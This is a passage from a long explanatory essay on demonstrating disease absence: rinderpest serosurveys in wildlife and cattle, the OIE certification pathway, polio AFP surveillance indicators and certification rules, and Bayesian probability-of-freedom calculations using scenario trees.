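African buffalo had several advantages over cattle for antibody sampling. Nobody vaccinated them, so their antibodies could not have come from vaccine. They were highly susceptible to rinderpest and caught it from cattle, so testing them could reveal an infection that the cattle's owners had missed. Kock found no sign that wild herds kept the virus going on their own, since it disappeared from them soon after an epidemic. *Re-infection of wildlife populations with rinderpest virus* (2006), which reports results from 864 wild animals, reached the same view but added that it still needed proof in the Somali-inhabited region of eastern Africa.

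Buffalo herds also required very few samples. After rinderpest had been through a herd, OIE expected 99% of the exposed animals to have antibodies, so it considered five animals enough for a herd of 300. If 99% are positive, the chance that all five are negative is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. Even if the epidemic had infected only half the herd, the chance would be one in 32. Cattle needed 59 samples because the survey had to detect antibodies in as few as 5% of them.

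The five animals had to have been alive when the virus might have come through, and the laboratory had to combine two antibody tests, since either alone could miss some positives. Older animals could provide evidence about earlier years. In 2002 a team sampled 35 buffalo from all 15 herds in Garamba National Park in the Democratic Republic of Congo, some of them more than 20 years old, and found no antibodies. Kock inferred that the virus had probably been absent for about that long. Sending trained teams to immobilise wild buffalo was expensive, but he argued that the small numbers made it competitive with testing cattle. Buffalo sampling could not replace the cattle surveys, because a herd without antibodies was evidence only about the cattle it had been in contact with.

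### When a test came back positive

No blood test is perfect, so large surveys of an uninfected population produce some false positives. If a test wrongly reacts to one uninfected cow in 200, a survey of 4,500 cattle in a country with no rinderpest will produce about 22 positives. As the infection becomes rarer, a larger share of the positives are false. Countries could not have finished their surveys if officials had treated every positive as an outbreak.

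Officials could usually tell from the pattern of results whether a positive was false, because rinderpest rarely infected only one animal in a herd. Teams repeated doubtful tests by another method and went back to sample more animals of the right age. In 2003, 15 wild animals from places in southern Tanzania with earlier positive results all tested negative, and Kock concluded that the earlier positives had most probably been false. Near the Senegal River in Mauritania, two of 40 warthogs tested positive. Vets searched the area for sick livestock and wildlife, found none, and attributed the results to error. The search was a weak check if the virus could spread without obvious illness, and more blood samples would have been better evidence.

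Rinderpest tests can also react to antibodies against a related virus, which causes *peste des petits ruminants* in sheep and goats. In 2004 vets sampled 25 young buffalo in Zakouma National Park in Chad. One rinderpest test was positive for 14 of them, and the standard test was positive for none. A third test was weakly positive for six, of which three had antibodies to the sheep and goat virus, while results for the other three were inconclusive. Kock took this as evidence that Zakouma had been free of rinderpest for at least six years. He was probably right, given the standard test's results, but that test was known to be poor at detecting antibodies to the strain then circulating in eastern Africa.

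This kind of follow-up was also one-sided. Laboratories retested the positives but seldom the negatives, so the checks could lower the count of infections but rarely raise it. The current rules handle this by separating suspected cases from confirmed ones. WOAH treats an animal with rinderpest antibodies as a suspected case, even if it looks healthy. Antibodies confirm a case only if the animal also shows signs of recent infection or has a link to an outbreak.

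### Asking the herders

Blood surveys were slow and costly, and wars closed some of the areas that mattered most. From the 1990s, vets working in eastern Africa developed *participatory disease searching*. They asked livestock keepers which diseases they had seen, where and when, and followed up anything that resembled rinderpest. This drew on herders' years of daily observation, which a vet could not match in an hour's visit. The African Union's animal health bureau disparaged the method at first but later adopted it, and FAO programmes used it in Pakistan and Afghanistan, according to Roeder and Rich.

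Interviews with herders were good for tracing old outbreaks and choosing where to take blood, but they could not show that a mild strain of rinderpest had disappeared. Herders often missed the illness it caused and, since it caused them few losses, had little reason to remember it.

Vets tested the whole surveillance system by looking for other diseases, much as smallpox searchers had looked for chickenpox. Foot-and-mouth disease and several other cattle infections also cause mouth sores or diarrhoea, and the IAEA reasoned that a veterinary service that found these at their usual rate would find rinderpest too. But most African countries did not know the usual rate, and the IAEA could only advise them to set a reasonable target from the data they had. This reasoning is also more convincing for severe rinderpest than for the mild kind.

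### From the last vaccination to recognised freedom

African governments had seen rinderpest return after nobody checked that it was gone. Between 1962 and 1976 they vaccinated cattle in 22 countries under a campaign called Joint Project 15, and the disease became rare. It survived unnoticed in a few places, including among herds that moved between Mauritania and Mali. The campaign left each national veterinary service to deal with any remaining infection and had no mandate to check whether it did. In the early 1980s rinderpest again spread across much of Africa south of the Sahara.

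In 1989 OIE brought experts together in Paris to set out how a country should get from mass vaccination to proven freedom. Their scheme became known as the *OIE pathway*, and it had three stages:

1. *Provisional freedom from disease*. When mass vaccination ended, a country could declare itself provisionally free. It then had to find and stamp out any remaining infection.
2. *Freedom from disease*. The country had to have gone at least five years without a detected case of illness and at least three without vaccine. It also had to show that its surveillance would have found sick animals and that it had investigated every suspicious illness.
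3. *Freedom from infection*. Antibody surveys had to find no sign of the virus in cattle born since vaccination, and countries with many susceptible wild animals had to sample those too.

The whole process took six to seven years from the last case, or four to five from the end of vaccination. Governments could follow it because each step had a test that they and their neighbours could check. It was also much cheaper than vaccinating forever, which helped persuade reluctant veterinary services. They had to recall leftover vaccine, because a few forgotten doses in a district store could produce misleading antibodies if someone used them years later.

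In 2007 OIE replaced the three stages with a single application based on two years of surveillance. This relaxed the rules less than it appears to. OIE reasoned that most countries had by then stopped vaccinating long enough ago to have plenty of unvaccinated cattle, and a country without them still had to wait. Two years of surveys are also much better than one. If each survey has a 5% chance of missing infection present in 1% of herds, the chance that both miss it is one in 400, provided they do not have the same gap in coverage, such as a district that neither could reach.

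A country could apply on historical grounds, without testing any blood, if it had not vaccinated against rinderpest or detected it for 25 years and had maintained adequate surveillance for at least the last ten. The rule made sense because OIE associated mild strains with partly vaccinated cattle and severe epidemics with unvaccinated ones. After 25 years without vaccine, almost no animal would have been immune, so the virus would probably have caused deaths that nobody could overlook. The absence of sick cattle was therefore good evidence of freedom from rinderpest in such a country, but not in a recently vaccinated one.

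OIE's first list, in 2000, recognised countries on these historical grounds. According to FAO's *EMPRES Transboundary Animal Diseases Bulletin* (2011), OIE's Scientific Commission evaluated more than 260 applications between 1999 and 2011, with help from a group of rinderpest specialists after 2004. A joint committee of FAO and OIE later reviewed the results. Recognised countries had to confirm their status every year. By 2009, Roeder and Rich noted, some countries had lost interest because other diseases troubled them more, and several countries that still lacked recognition were hard to engage.

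### The Somali ecosystem

The last suspected refuge of rinderpest was the Somali ecosystem, the grazing lands of southern Somalia, north-eastern Kenya and south-eastern Ethiopia. Cattle crossed the borders in search of water and pasture, and Somalia had been without a functioning state since 1991. Genetic tests had separated the African viruses into two lineages. The first, found in Sudan and Ethiopia, was last reported in 1998. The second had caused the Tsavo epidemic, and investigators suspected it had come from southern Somalia or north-eastern Kenya, where it could have gone unnoticed for several years.

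Routine antibody sampling of buffalo revealed the 2001 outbreak in Kenya's Meru National Park. Vets returned to the park and found young buffalo that were infected and visibly ill, and a genetic test identified rinderpest. The epidemic followed an influx of cattle after a long drought and ended within six months. Cattle had presumably brought the virus, but surveillance of cattle had not detected it. Kock concluded that the existing methods for cattle were inadequate and that wildlife sampling had been the only reliable way to follow this strain in eastern Africa. His own programme had produced the wildlife results, but the events at Meru support his conclusion.

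UN News' *Deadly livestock virus threatening to break out of Africa, UN agency warns* reported that FAO also believed the virus survived in the region and might reach Arabia with traded cattle. No more cases appeared after that. Following the inconclusive illness among cattle in Garissa in 2003, vets searched for rinderpest in wildlife along the Somali border, by air and on the ground, and found none. In late 2004 a team tested 123 wild animals born since 1998 in Garissa and three neighbouring districts. The regional laboratory found weak antibodies in a warthog and a buffalo, but the international reference laboratory found none, and the final count of positive animals was zero.

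At the end of 2004, Kock thought the virus might be extinct or might still be circulating at a low level between epidemics. Earlier records suggested that epidemics of this or a similar strain had perhaps returned every 10 to 15 years, so three years without detected cases after Meru were weak evidence of extinction. Five years later, Roeder and Rich were certain that the virus had stopped circulating, but they mentioned continuing arguments over whether it had persisted after 2001. The African Union's programme set up a special unit for Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia in 2006, partly to settle these arguments.

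Antibody surveys suited this dispute well. Rinderpest had no carrier state, and wildlife apparently could not sustain it, so the virus could survive between epidemics only by continuing to infect cattle. If it had survived, some cattle in each new unvaccinated generation should have had antibodies, even if no herder had seen a sick cow.

Between September 2002 and November 2007, Somali vets collected 28,700 blood samples at 1,608 sites, mostly in central and southern Somalia. They had no list of herds, so they chose sites by random map coordinates. *The dynamics of rinderpest in nomadic pastoral systems* describes one such survey, which took 9,216 samples from cattle aged one to three at 562 sites. The teams also questioned more than 1,300 herders and collected 1,425 specimens during disease searches. Some cattle had antibodies, but the share fell over time, and surveys in the neighbouring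 parts of Kenya and Ethiopia found few or none. The share would be expected to fall if the virus had died out and older infected or vaccinated animals were passing out of the sampled age group. If the virus had still been spreading steadily, newly infected calves would have kept the share up.

The evidence from Somalia had two weaknesses. The standard cattle test was poor at detecting antibodies to this lineage, so a negative result was weaker evidence of absence there than in Pakistan. Although buffalo had revealed the infection at Meru, hardly anyone had sampled wildlife in Somalia. Kock called this a singular failure of the Somali programme, and the completed surveys included just 97 warthogs.

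The end of vaccination compensated for much of this. Vets had stopped vaccinating by 2006, and each year afterwards more cattle had no protection. A surviving virus would have had more animals to infect and a better chance of causing severe disease, although according to OIE's standard, mild strains might not become more virulent as immunity declined. Nobody confirmed another case, and in 2010, nine years after Meru, OIE recognised Somalia as free of rinderpest.

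## Measuring the quality of surveillance: polio and the three-year rule

Vets could detect mild rinderpest in the blood of young cattle because vaccination had stopped. The polio programme could not do the same while it was still giving children live vaccine, so it had to look for the few infected people who become paralysed.

Among people without immunity, wild poliovirus type 1 paralyses roughly one in 200 of those it infects, type 3 one in 1,000 and type 2 one in 2,000. Most of the others feel nothing, and the rest usually have a short illness resembling flu or a stomach upset. The formula that gave 299 herds for rinderpest also gives the number of infections needed for a 95% chance of at least one paralysis case.

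| Wild type | Infections per paralysed person | Infections for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | about 600 |
| 2 | 2,000 | about 6,000 |
| 3 | 1,000 | about 3,000 |

Type 2 could therefore infect thousands of children before anyone had reason to suspect it, whereas even the first smallpox patient in a village had a rash. Missing a case also mattered more, because if a clinic failed to report a child paralysed by type 2, the next such child might appear only after another 2,000 infections.

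Vaccination can make the virus even harder to detect. The injected vaccine, which contains killed virus, protects people well against paralysis but less well against infection of the intestine, so they can still pass the virus on. In 2013 an imported wild virus spread in Israel, which had been using the injected vaccine, but paralysed nobody. Sewage samples revealed it (Badizadegan and Thompson, 2025, *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*).

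### From the paralysed child to the laboratory

The programme's main tool is surveillance for *acute flaccid paralysis* (AFP), the sudden limp weakness of a limb. Health workers are supposed to report every child under 15 who develops it, whatever they think the cause is. A laboratory then tests for polio, but a case can be missed at any step.

The family first has to bring the child to someone who will report the weakness. Some families go to a traditional healer instead, or live days from a clinic, so programmes recruit informants outside the health service. Community volunteers remain a critical part of the system in Afghanistan, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*, which covers the November 2025 meeting.

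The health worker then has to report the case. A doctor who is confident that a child has Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, may see no reason to tell a polio officer. Clinics that have seen no paralysis must also send a report, called a zero report. Without it, officials could not tell a clinic with no cases from one that had stopped looking. Smith, Leke and colleagues explain in *Certification of polio eradication* that the Global Commission wanted at least 80% of these routine reports to arrive on time.

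An investigator should see the child within 48 hours of the report and arrange for two stool samples. The samples are adequate if they are collected at least 24 hours apart and within 14 days of the start of paralysis, and reach the laboratory cold and in good condition. Children shed the virus intermittently, and shed less of it as the weeks pass, so one late sample from a child with polio may well contain none.

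Transport of samples can also fail. Afghanistan sends its samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, but the border with Pakistan closed and no samples could cross from 12 October 2025. Northern Yemen had a similar backlog. By late October Afghanistan had reported 9 cases of wild polio for the year, and its total for 2025 was eventually 21. Some of the other 12 children fell ill later, but others were presumably already paralysed by then.

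The laboratory tries to grow the virus in cell cultures, then determines its type and whether it is wild or came from the vaccine. Genetic sequencing shows how closely it resembles viruses from earlier samples. If it has no close relative among them, the virus has been spreading undetected, perhaps for years.

Where the samples were inadequate, someone examines the child again 60 days after the paralysis began, because polio often leaves lasting weakness. An expert committee then classifies the case, and if it cannot rule polio out, it records the case as "polio-compatible", which in effect means that surveillance failed. Investigators can sometimes still identify a case by testing the child's contacts. In October 2026, one of six newly confirmed Afghan cases was identified this way, according to Herriman (2026), in *Afghanistan reports 6 wild poliovius cases in past week*. The six children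 had become paralysed about six to eight weeks before the announcement.

If each of five steps keeps 90% of the cases that reach it, the system confirms only 59% of paralytic cases, or about one for every 340 infections with type 1 and one for every 3,400 with type 2. Modellers have become less optimistic about these losses. In 2008 some assumed that good AFP surveillance would detect the first case of any outbreak. More recently, Badizadegan, Thompson and others assumed that in 2019–2024 it would take three to five cases, depending on a country's income, to trigger a response. For type 1 that means some 600 to 1,000 infections.

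### Counting paralysis that is not polio

Once polio is gone, a programme has no polio cases to test its surveillance on. But children also develop acute flaccid paralysis (AFP) for other reasons, at a fairly predictable rate. Each year, at least one in 100,000 children under 15 should develop non-polio AFP, so a country with 10 million children under 15 should find at least 100 such cases. If it finds 20 and none is polio, it has missed most of its paralysed children and would probably have missed a child with polio too. If it finds 150 and none is polio, that is good evidence that the virus is rare or absent in the places those children came from.

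Smallpox searchers had used chickenpox in much the same way, and vets had used other cattle diseases. But polio officers had a rough figure they could apply to every country, every year, without a special survey.

A rate of 1 per 100,000 was one of the standards for the Americas, the first region to seek certification, and the Global Commission adopted it for the world. The programme later raised the target to 2 or more in places at risk. Officers who search hard can find more still. The rate among Afghanistan's nomads has been above 3 since 2020, according to GPEI's *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification*, on the commission's 2024 meeting. A country whose true rate is 3 can meet the original standard while missing two-thirds of its paralysed children.

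A country can also have a good national rate when nobody searches one of its regions. Suppose that nine million of a country's children live within reach of clinics and one million live in a war zone. If officers find 2.3 cases per 100,000 among the nine million and none in the war zone, the national rate is 2.07, which meets the higher target. Polio is most likely to survive in the war zone, because vaccinators cannot get there either. Checking the rate in each district helps, but small districts have too few cases for the rate to be reliable. At a rate of 2 per 100,000, a district with 30,000 children would average 0.6 cases a year, so it has a 55% chance of seeing none even if every case is reported.

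The target can also distort reporting. An officer who needs two more cases by December may record a child with an old injury as having AFP. That raises the rate without making the programme any more likely to find polio.

### Stool samples and sewage

The second main indicator is the share of AFP cases with adequate stool samples. Smith and colleagues give the minimum as 80%, and some other documents give 85%. A high share shows that officers reach reported children quickly and that the samples arrive in good condition, but it gives no information about unreported children.

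In 2024, 28 districts in Pakistan collected adequate samples from fewer than 80% of cases, including Killa Abdullah, near the Afghan border, with 58%. In 2025, 147 districts met the 80% target, up from 128, and every district met the target for non-polio acute flaccid paralysis. The two indicators have to be combined. A district that reports 3 cases per 100,000 and gets adequate samples from 58% of them has properly tested 1.74 per 100,000, while one that reports only 2 but gets adequate samples from 90% has properly tested 1.8.

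The third indicator applies to sewage. Programmes expect at least half of the samples from a collection site to contain enteroviruses, the group of common intestinal viruses that includes poliovirus. Some children in any large community will be shedding one, so if a site rarely yields any, it probably drains too few homes or its samples spoil on the way to the laboratory. In Africa, some sites consistently yield enteroviruses and others do less well. Meeting the target shows that the sampling and laboratory work, but only for the people whose waste reaches the site, so a site could pass every month while a village that doesn't drain into it has polio.

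Sewage can contain the virus when no child is paralysed, even where AFP surveillance is good. By late October 2025 Karachi had reported no case of wild polio that year, but its sewage kept testing positive for type 1.

### The three-year rule

The Americas had their last case of wild polio in Peru in 1991. An international commission waited three years, during which the countries most recently affected kept up good surveillance, and certified the region in 1994. The Global Commission first met in 1995 and adopted the same period. Under its criteria, nobody could have found wild poliovirus in a suspected case, a healthy person or an environmental sample in any WHO region for at least three years. Surveillance had to be of "certification standard" throughout, which meant that a country had to:

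1. find at least one case of non-polio AFP a year per 100,000 children under 15;
2. collect adequate stool samples from at least 80% of AFP cases;
3. send all the samples to a laboratory accredited by WHO.

Laboratories also had to secure or destroy their stocks of wild virus. The commission used the 48-hour investigations, routine reports and 60-day examinations as further checks, and a country could still pass if one or two of these were slightly below target. Countries that had long been free of polio and had good sanitation and strong health services could offer other evidence, such as general surveillance for enteroviruses.

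The commission certified whole regions, whereas the smallpox programme had certified individual countries. One infected country could therefore delay certification for its whole region. This was sensible because healthy travellers could carry poliovirus.

The choice of three years was almost as arbitrary as the smallpox programme's choice of two. The Americas started from the smallpox experience and allowed extra time for infections without paralysis. There was "little scientific basis" for the figure, according to GPEI's *Report from the Twenty-second Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2022), although later modelling suggested it was probably about right. Nobody had tested it separately for the three types of poliovirus.

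The type of poliovirus greatly affects how likely it is to go undetected. If a surviving virus infects 5,000 susceptible children a year and surveillance confirms one in five of those it paralyses, each type 1 infection has a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a confirmed case. The chance of three years without a confirmed case is then 0.999^15,000, or about one in three million. For type 2, the chance per infection is one in 10,000, and the virus would go undetected for three years 22% of the time. As with the smallpox calculation, these figures do not hold if the virus survives mainly where nobody looks.

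In 2021 the commission began to review the rule. It appointed an expert group, which consulted three teams of modellers working independently on Afghanistan and Pakistan. The modellers found that a shorter wait could be justified if surveillance was good enough. The group unanimously advised dropping the fixed period, and in June 2022 the commission agreed. For countries where the virus is endemic, the wait is now flexible but at least two years. Its length depends on the quality of surveillance, the risk in groups that surveillance reaches poorly, and other evidence such as the genetics of the last chains of infection. GPEI's *GCC reviews global certification criteria* explains that sewage sampling and genetic analysis could now give confidence sooner that transmission has stopped. GPEI's *Polio Certification* page still gives the requirement as at least three consecutive years.

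Tying the wait to the quality of surveillance makes more sense than a fixed period, but it gives the commission less protection from pressure to finish. In October 2024 GPEI's oversight board set a target of stopping type 1 by the end of 2025 and certifying its eradication by the end of 2027, which left only the minimum wait of two years. The board had not consulted the commission, which objected and asked to be consulted before anyone changed the dates again.

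The expert group was also reassured that all five regional certifications had proved correct, but Africa's record is less reassuring. Nigeria had gone two years without a known case when officials reported wild polio in the north-eastern state of Borno in August 2016, and the African region had to restart its count. A rule requiring only two years without a case could have allowed certification just before that report. The 2022 wording would also have required the commission to consider people whom surveillance reached poorly, and Borno had many.

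### Types 2 and 3, and Africa

The commission originally defined eradication as the end of all wild polioviruses together, but in 2015 it certified the eradication of type 2 alone, while Africa and the Eastern Mediterranean were still uncertified. In 2018 it concluded that the world could be ready for type 3 to be certified separately too, following the type 2 process as far as possible, according to GPEI's *Global Commission for the Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication (GCC) reviews criteria* (2018). It certified the eradication of type 3 the next year.

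Certifying one type of poliovirus as eradicated while another still spreads can be reasonable, because all three types cause the same paralysis and laboratories test for them in the same samples. Each time surveillance found wild type 1 in Nigeria or Pakistan, this showed that the system there could detect a wild poliovirus. The programme also kept finding type 2 strains descended from the vaccine, which was even more direct evidence that it would have found wild type 2.

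The lower paralysis rates made a long wait more important. In the example above, type 2 could easily have survived three years unnoticed, but its chance of going unnoticed for the sixteen years between the last detection and the certificate would have been about one in 3,000. For type 3, which the commission certified as eradicated after seven years, the chance would have been about one in 1,100. Surveillance varied widely over those years, so these figures are illustrations, not estimates.

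Africa had to complete its new three-year count before it could be certified. In August 2019, three years after the last detected case, the regional commission was about to check whether the virus had gone from the continent (Jerving, 2019, *Africa on path toward polio eradication*). On 25 August 2020, four years after that case, the commission declared that wild poliovirus had stopped spreading in WHO's African region, according to The Communication Initiative.

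The certificate covered only indigenous virus. In 2021 an imported type 1 virus paralysed a child in Malawi, and in 2022 it spread to Mozambique. WHO (2026) counts nine cases outside the endemic countries in those two years. At one paralysed child per 200 infections, nine cases suggest about 1,800 infections. The region kept its certificate, but the outbreak showed that a certified region can have substantial transmission again and needs surveillance able to find it. The Americas were certified more than thirty years ago, and the commission is now planning guidance on how certified regions should show that they would have detected type 1 if it had been circulating.

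### Type 1 in 2026

Type 1 once seemed close to extinction. WHO counted six cases worldwide in 2021, and some of Pakistan's core reservoirs, the areas where the virus had been hardest to eliminate, went almost 13 months without any detection. Reviewers in 2021 and 2022 judged Pakistan's surveillance sound, but warned that the virus was probably still spreading among poorly reached people along the Afghan border and among seasonal migrants. The virus later returned to the reservoirs. There were 12 cases in 2023, 99 in 2024 and 52 in 2025.

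In November 2025 the Global Commission judged it "highly unlikely" that transmission would stop by the end of 2026. Even if transmission did stop by then, the commission said, it could not certify eradication before 2029. It rated surveillance in both Afghanistan and Pakistan as high-quality, so its doubts were mainly about vaccination. Afghan teams had been unable to vaccinate from house to house for more than a year, and insecurity kept vaccinators out of parts of southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa in Pakistan.

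The 2026 figures support the commission's pessimism. Afghanistan had 42 cases by late October, twice its total for all of 2025. Afghan health authorities blamed the mass return of refugees from Pakistan, Xinhua reported. Pakistan announced its 12th case on 4 December, in a five-year-old from Bannu, a district in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 12th polio case of 2026* (2026) says poor security there has left children unvaccinated. The two countries' 54 cases already exceed the world total for 2025, and samples still in transit may add more. If the last infection anywhere had occurred on the day of Pakistan's announcement, the two-year minimum would run until December 2028.

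## Calculating the probability of absence from years without detection

The polio commission now lets the wait for certification depend on the quality of surveillance, so somebody has to work out how many months without a detection are enough. The usual method converts those months into a *probability of freedom*, the probability that the infection is absent, or rarer than the design prevalence, given that surveillance has found nothing. To calculate it, epidemiologists need to know how good the search was, and to estimate how likely the infection was to be there before the search began and how likely it is to come back.

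### Two statements about 95%

OIE's rinderpest surveys had a 95% chance of finding the virus if it was present at the design prevalence. That figure held wherever vets carried out the survey properly, but it does not mean that a country with a clean survey had a 95% probability of being free of rinderpest. That probability also depends on how likely the virus was to be there before the survey.

Suppose that a hundred countries have had rinderpest recently, that 20 of them are now free of the virus, and that all hundred carry out the survey. The 20 free countries find nothing. The survey has a 5% chance of missing the virus in each of the other 80, so about four of those find nothing either. A country with a clean survey therefore has about a 20/24, or 83%, probability of being free. Now suppose that a hundred countries have seen no rinderpest for decades and that 90 of them are free. The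 same survey gives 90 correct clean results and, on average, 0.5 false ones, so a country with a clean result has a 99.4% probability of being free.

The 20% and the 90% are *prior probabilities*, the probability of freedom before the search. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts the same counting into a formula. If *f* is the prior probability of freedom and *s* is the chance that the search would find the infection if it were present, then

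P(free, given that the search found nothing) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

The numerator is the chance that the country is free. The denominator adds the chance that the infection is present but the search missed it, which would also give a clean result. The formula assumes that a free country always gets a clean result, which is reasonable where laboratories retest every positive until they have confirmed it or ruled it out.

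With a prior of 50% and a search that has a 95% chance of success, the formula gives a 95.2% probability of absence. The two statements then nearly agree, which may be why people confuse them. Anyone who treats them as the same is in effect assuming a prior of about 50%. An advantage of the first statement is that it doesn't require agreement on a prior. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (2024) lists the two as successive generations of surveillance standard, with the probability of freedom as the later one.

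### Adding up silent months

Polio surveillance runs all the time, so modellers usually work month by month. If the system has a monthly sensitivity *Se*, the chance that it misses a virus that is present for *n* months in a row is (1 − Se)^n, and the probability of freedom after *n* silent months is

P(free) = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − Se)^n)

With a prior of 50% and a monthly sensitivity of 8%, one month without detection raises the probability of absence only to 52%. The probability reaches 73% after a year and passes 95% after 36 months. The table gives the number of months without detection needed to reach 95% for other values.

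| Monthly sensitivity | Prior 10% | Prior 50% | Prior 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 8% | 62 | 36 | 9 |
| 5% | 101 | 58 | 15 |
| 0% | never | never | never |

The reason is easier to see in terms of odds. At a sensitivity of 8%, each silent month multiplies the odds that the virus is still present by 0.92, whatever the starting odds. Someone who starts at nine to one in favour of presence and someone who starts at nine to one against it therefore adjust their odds by the same factor each month, but the first needs many more silent months to become equally confident that the virus is gone. In the bottom row the odds never change. This row describes the town with no clinic and no health workers, whose reports of zero cases gave the ministry no evidence about whether the virus was present.

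Like the earlier calculations for smallpox and polio, this one greatly overestimates how much each year without detection raises the probability of absence if the virus survives mainly among people whom surveillance never reaches.

### Why waiting stops helping

So far the virus could only have been there from the start. It can also arrive from abroad, and a traveller who brought it last month has hardly had time to cause a detectable case. Let *i* be the monthly risk that someone reintroduces the infection and starts it spreading. Each month, reintroduction adds about *i* to the probability that the infection is present, while a silent month removes a fraction *Se* of that probability. Early on, the silence removes much more than reintroduction adds. As the probability of infection falls, a fixed fraction of it becomes a smaller and smaller amount, until the two are equal. At that point

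probability of infection × Se = i

so the probability of freedom levels off near 1 − i/Se, however long the silence lasts.

With *i* at one in a thousand and *Se* at 8%, the probability of absence cannot rise above about 98.8%. The reintroduction risk delays reaching 95% only slightly, from 36 months to 39, but it makes 99% unattainable. If monthly sensitivity were 1%, the ceiling would be 90%, and no period without detection would justify 95%. Only better surveillance or fewer importations can raise the ceiling.

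When confidence reaches its ceiling, almost all the remaining doubt is about recent arrivals, while the probability that the original chain of infection has survived keeps falling towards zero. The distinction matters to a commission because a regional certificate covers only indigenous virus. Once the virus is gone worldwide, it could come only from laboratories and other stores, so the risk of reintroduction should become much smaller.

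Australia's polio surveillance shows the ceiling in practice. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009), in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance*, estimated that it had an 8.2% chance each month of detecting wild poliovirus if one person in 100,000 was infected. Health officials had found one imported case in the 360 months from 1978 to 2007. At that rate of reintroduction, the formula gives a ceiling of about 97%. Starting from a prior of 50%, the study estimated a 96.9% probability of absence after five years without detection. Without any risk of reintroduction, it would have been 99.4%.

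Australia's one case in 30 years is a thin basis for estimating a rate of introduction, and a country that has kept an infection out altogether has even less to go on. According to the 2024 review, the risk of introduction in such a country is almost impossible to estimate from data because there are too few comparable events. Modellers must then rely on judgement, and where surveillance is weak, that judgement can cap the probability of freedom that the country can ever reach.

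### Scenario trees

To get a figure like 8.2%, epidemiologists have to combine the chances of everything that can go wrong between an infection and a report. Most use a *scenario tree*, a method that Martin, Cameron and Greiner (2007), in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, developed for livestock diseases. Until then, vets had calculated probabilities from properly designed random surveys but judged other evidence, such as slaughterhouse inspections and farmers' reports, informally. A scenario tree lets them put numbers on that evidence too.

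The tree starts from one infected individual and follows the steps needed to detect the infection. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps along a branch gives the probability of detection by that route. For polio, one branch runs from the paralysed child to the laboratory. The tree also splits wherever these probabilities differ between groups, such as regions or age groups.

Watkins and colleagues built a tree of this kind for Australia, and its inputs are simple enough to work through by hand. Take an infected child under five in the state of Victoria. The most likely chance that the infection causes AFP is 0.5%. Doctors in Victoria had been notifying AFP at about 65% of the expected rate, so the chance of notification is 0.65. Adequate stool samples had followed in about 30% of cases, and the laboratory detects the virus in 97% of samples that contain it. The product is

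0.005 × 0.65 × 0.30 × 0.97 ≈ 0.00095

or about one in 1,050. In Queensland, where notification met the expected rate and about 45% of cases had adequate samples, the same child would have had a chance of about one in 450. The study doubled the risk of paralysis for older children, and so their chance of detection.

Surveillance is very unlikely to detect the infection in any one child but, as with the herds in a rinderpest survey, detecting it in one is enough. At one infection per 100,000 people, Australia would have had about 199 infected people, some 40 of them under 15 if infection did not depend on age. An average chance of about one in 470 per month of detecting each of those 40 would give the 8.2% monthly chance of detecting at least one.

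At one infection per million people, or about 20 in the whole country, the monthly sensitivity was 0.9%, and five years without detection raised the probability of freedom from 50% to only 56.5%. The surveillance was the same in both calculations, but five years without detection were good evidence against 200 infections and almost none against 20. Watkins and colleagues thought that at one infection per million the virus might be close to dying out on its own, which is the best argument for not demanding more evidence.

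A scenario tree can also combine evidence from different animals. In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) investigated whether Sweden, Finland and Norway were free of a fox tapeworm that causes serious disease in people. Foxes carry the adult worm, while rodents, pigs and wild boar can carry its larvae. Sweden examined about 300 foxes in a typical year and inspected about 9,000 outdoor pigs at slaughter.

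The pigs provided much weaker evidence of absence than the foxes, even though thirty times as many were examined. For an infected pig, the most likely values were a 10% chance that a meat inspector would notice the liver damage, a 20% chance that he would then send a sample and a 40% chance that the laboratory would recognise the parasite, which together give a one in 125 chance of detection. Infected pigs are also rare in infected countries, and the study assumed one in 10,000. At that rate, examining 9,000 pigs gave about a 0.7% chance of finding the tapeworm in a year. The usual fox test detected about 84% of infected foxes, and the study assumed that 1% of foxes would be infected, so testing 300 foxes gave about a 92% chance.

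The study estimated a 98% probability that Finland was free of the tapeworm at the end of 2009, with the same figure for Norway and 99% for Sweden. Early in 2011, about when the paper appeared, Swedish vets found the tapeworm in a fox. It may have arrived after 2009, or it may already have been there in far fewer than 1% of foxes. The calculation was not meant to rule out an infection that rare, but a reader who saw only "99% free" could hardly have known that.

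Multiplying the chances that each source misses the infection gives the chance that all of them miss it. If paralysis reports would detect the virus in 5% of months and sewage tests in 3%, both would miss it in 0.95 × 0.97, or 92.15%, of months, so the combined sensitivity is just under 8%. This is correct only if one source is no more likely to miss the virus when the other does. Martin, Cameron and Greiner included ways to allow for sources that fail together, but these require knowing how strongly the sources are linked.

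The 2024 review describes scenario trees as the reference method for countries claiming freedom from an animal disease. Experts have also used them to judge whether surveillance would show that vaccinated poultry were free of bird flu, as described in *Vaccination of poultry against highly pathogenic avian influenza*.

### The models behind polio's three years

When the Americas chose a three-year waiting period for polio, nobody had such a tree for the disease. For the first calculations, Eichner and Dietz (1996), in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis*, simulated the spread of poliovirus among 200,000 people, choosing at random who infected whom and which infections caused paralysis. They assumed that doctors would report every paralysed child. To estimate the probability that the virus is still spreading after two years without a case, a modeller using their approach takes every two-year stretch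 without a case in the simulated histories and calculates the share in which the virus was still spreading.

After two years without detection, that share could be as high as 38%. It took more than three years to fall below 5%, and after five years it was between 0.1% and 1%. The simulation contains an implicit prior, because the share depends on how often the simulated virus dies out, which depends on how much vaccination the modellers assume.

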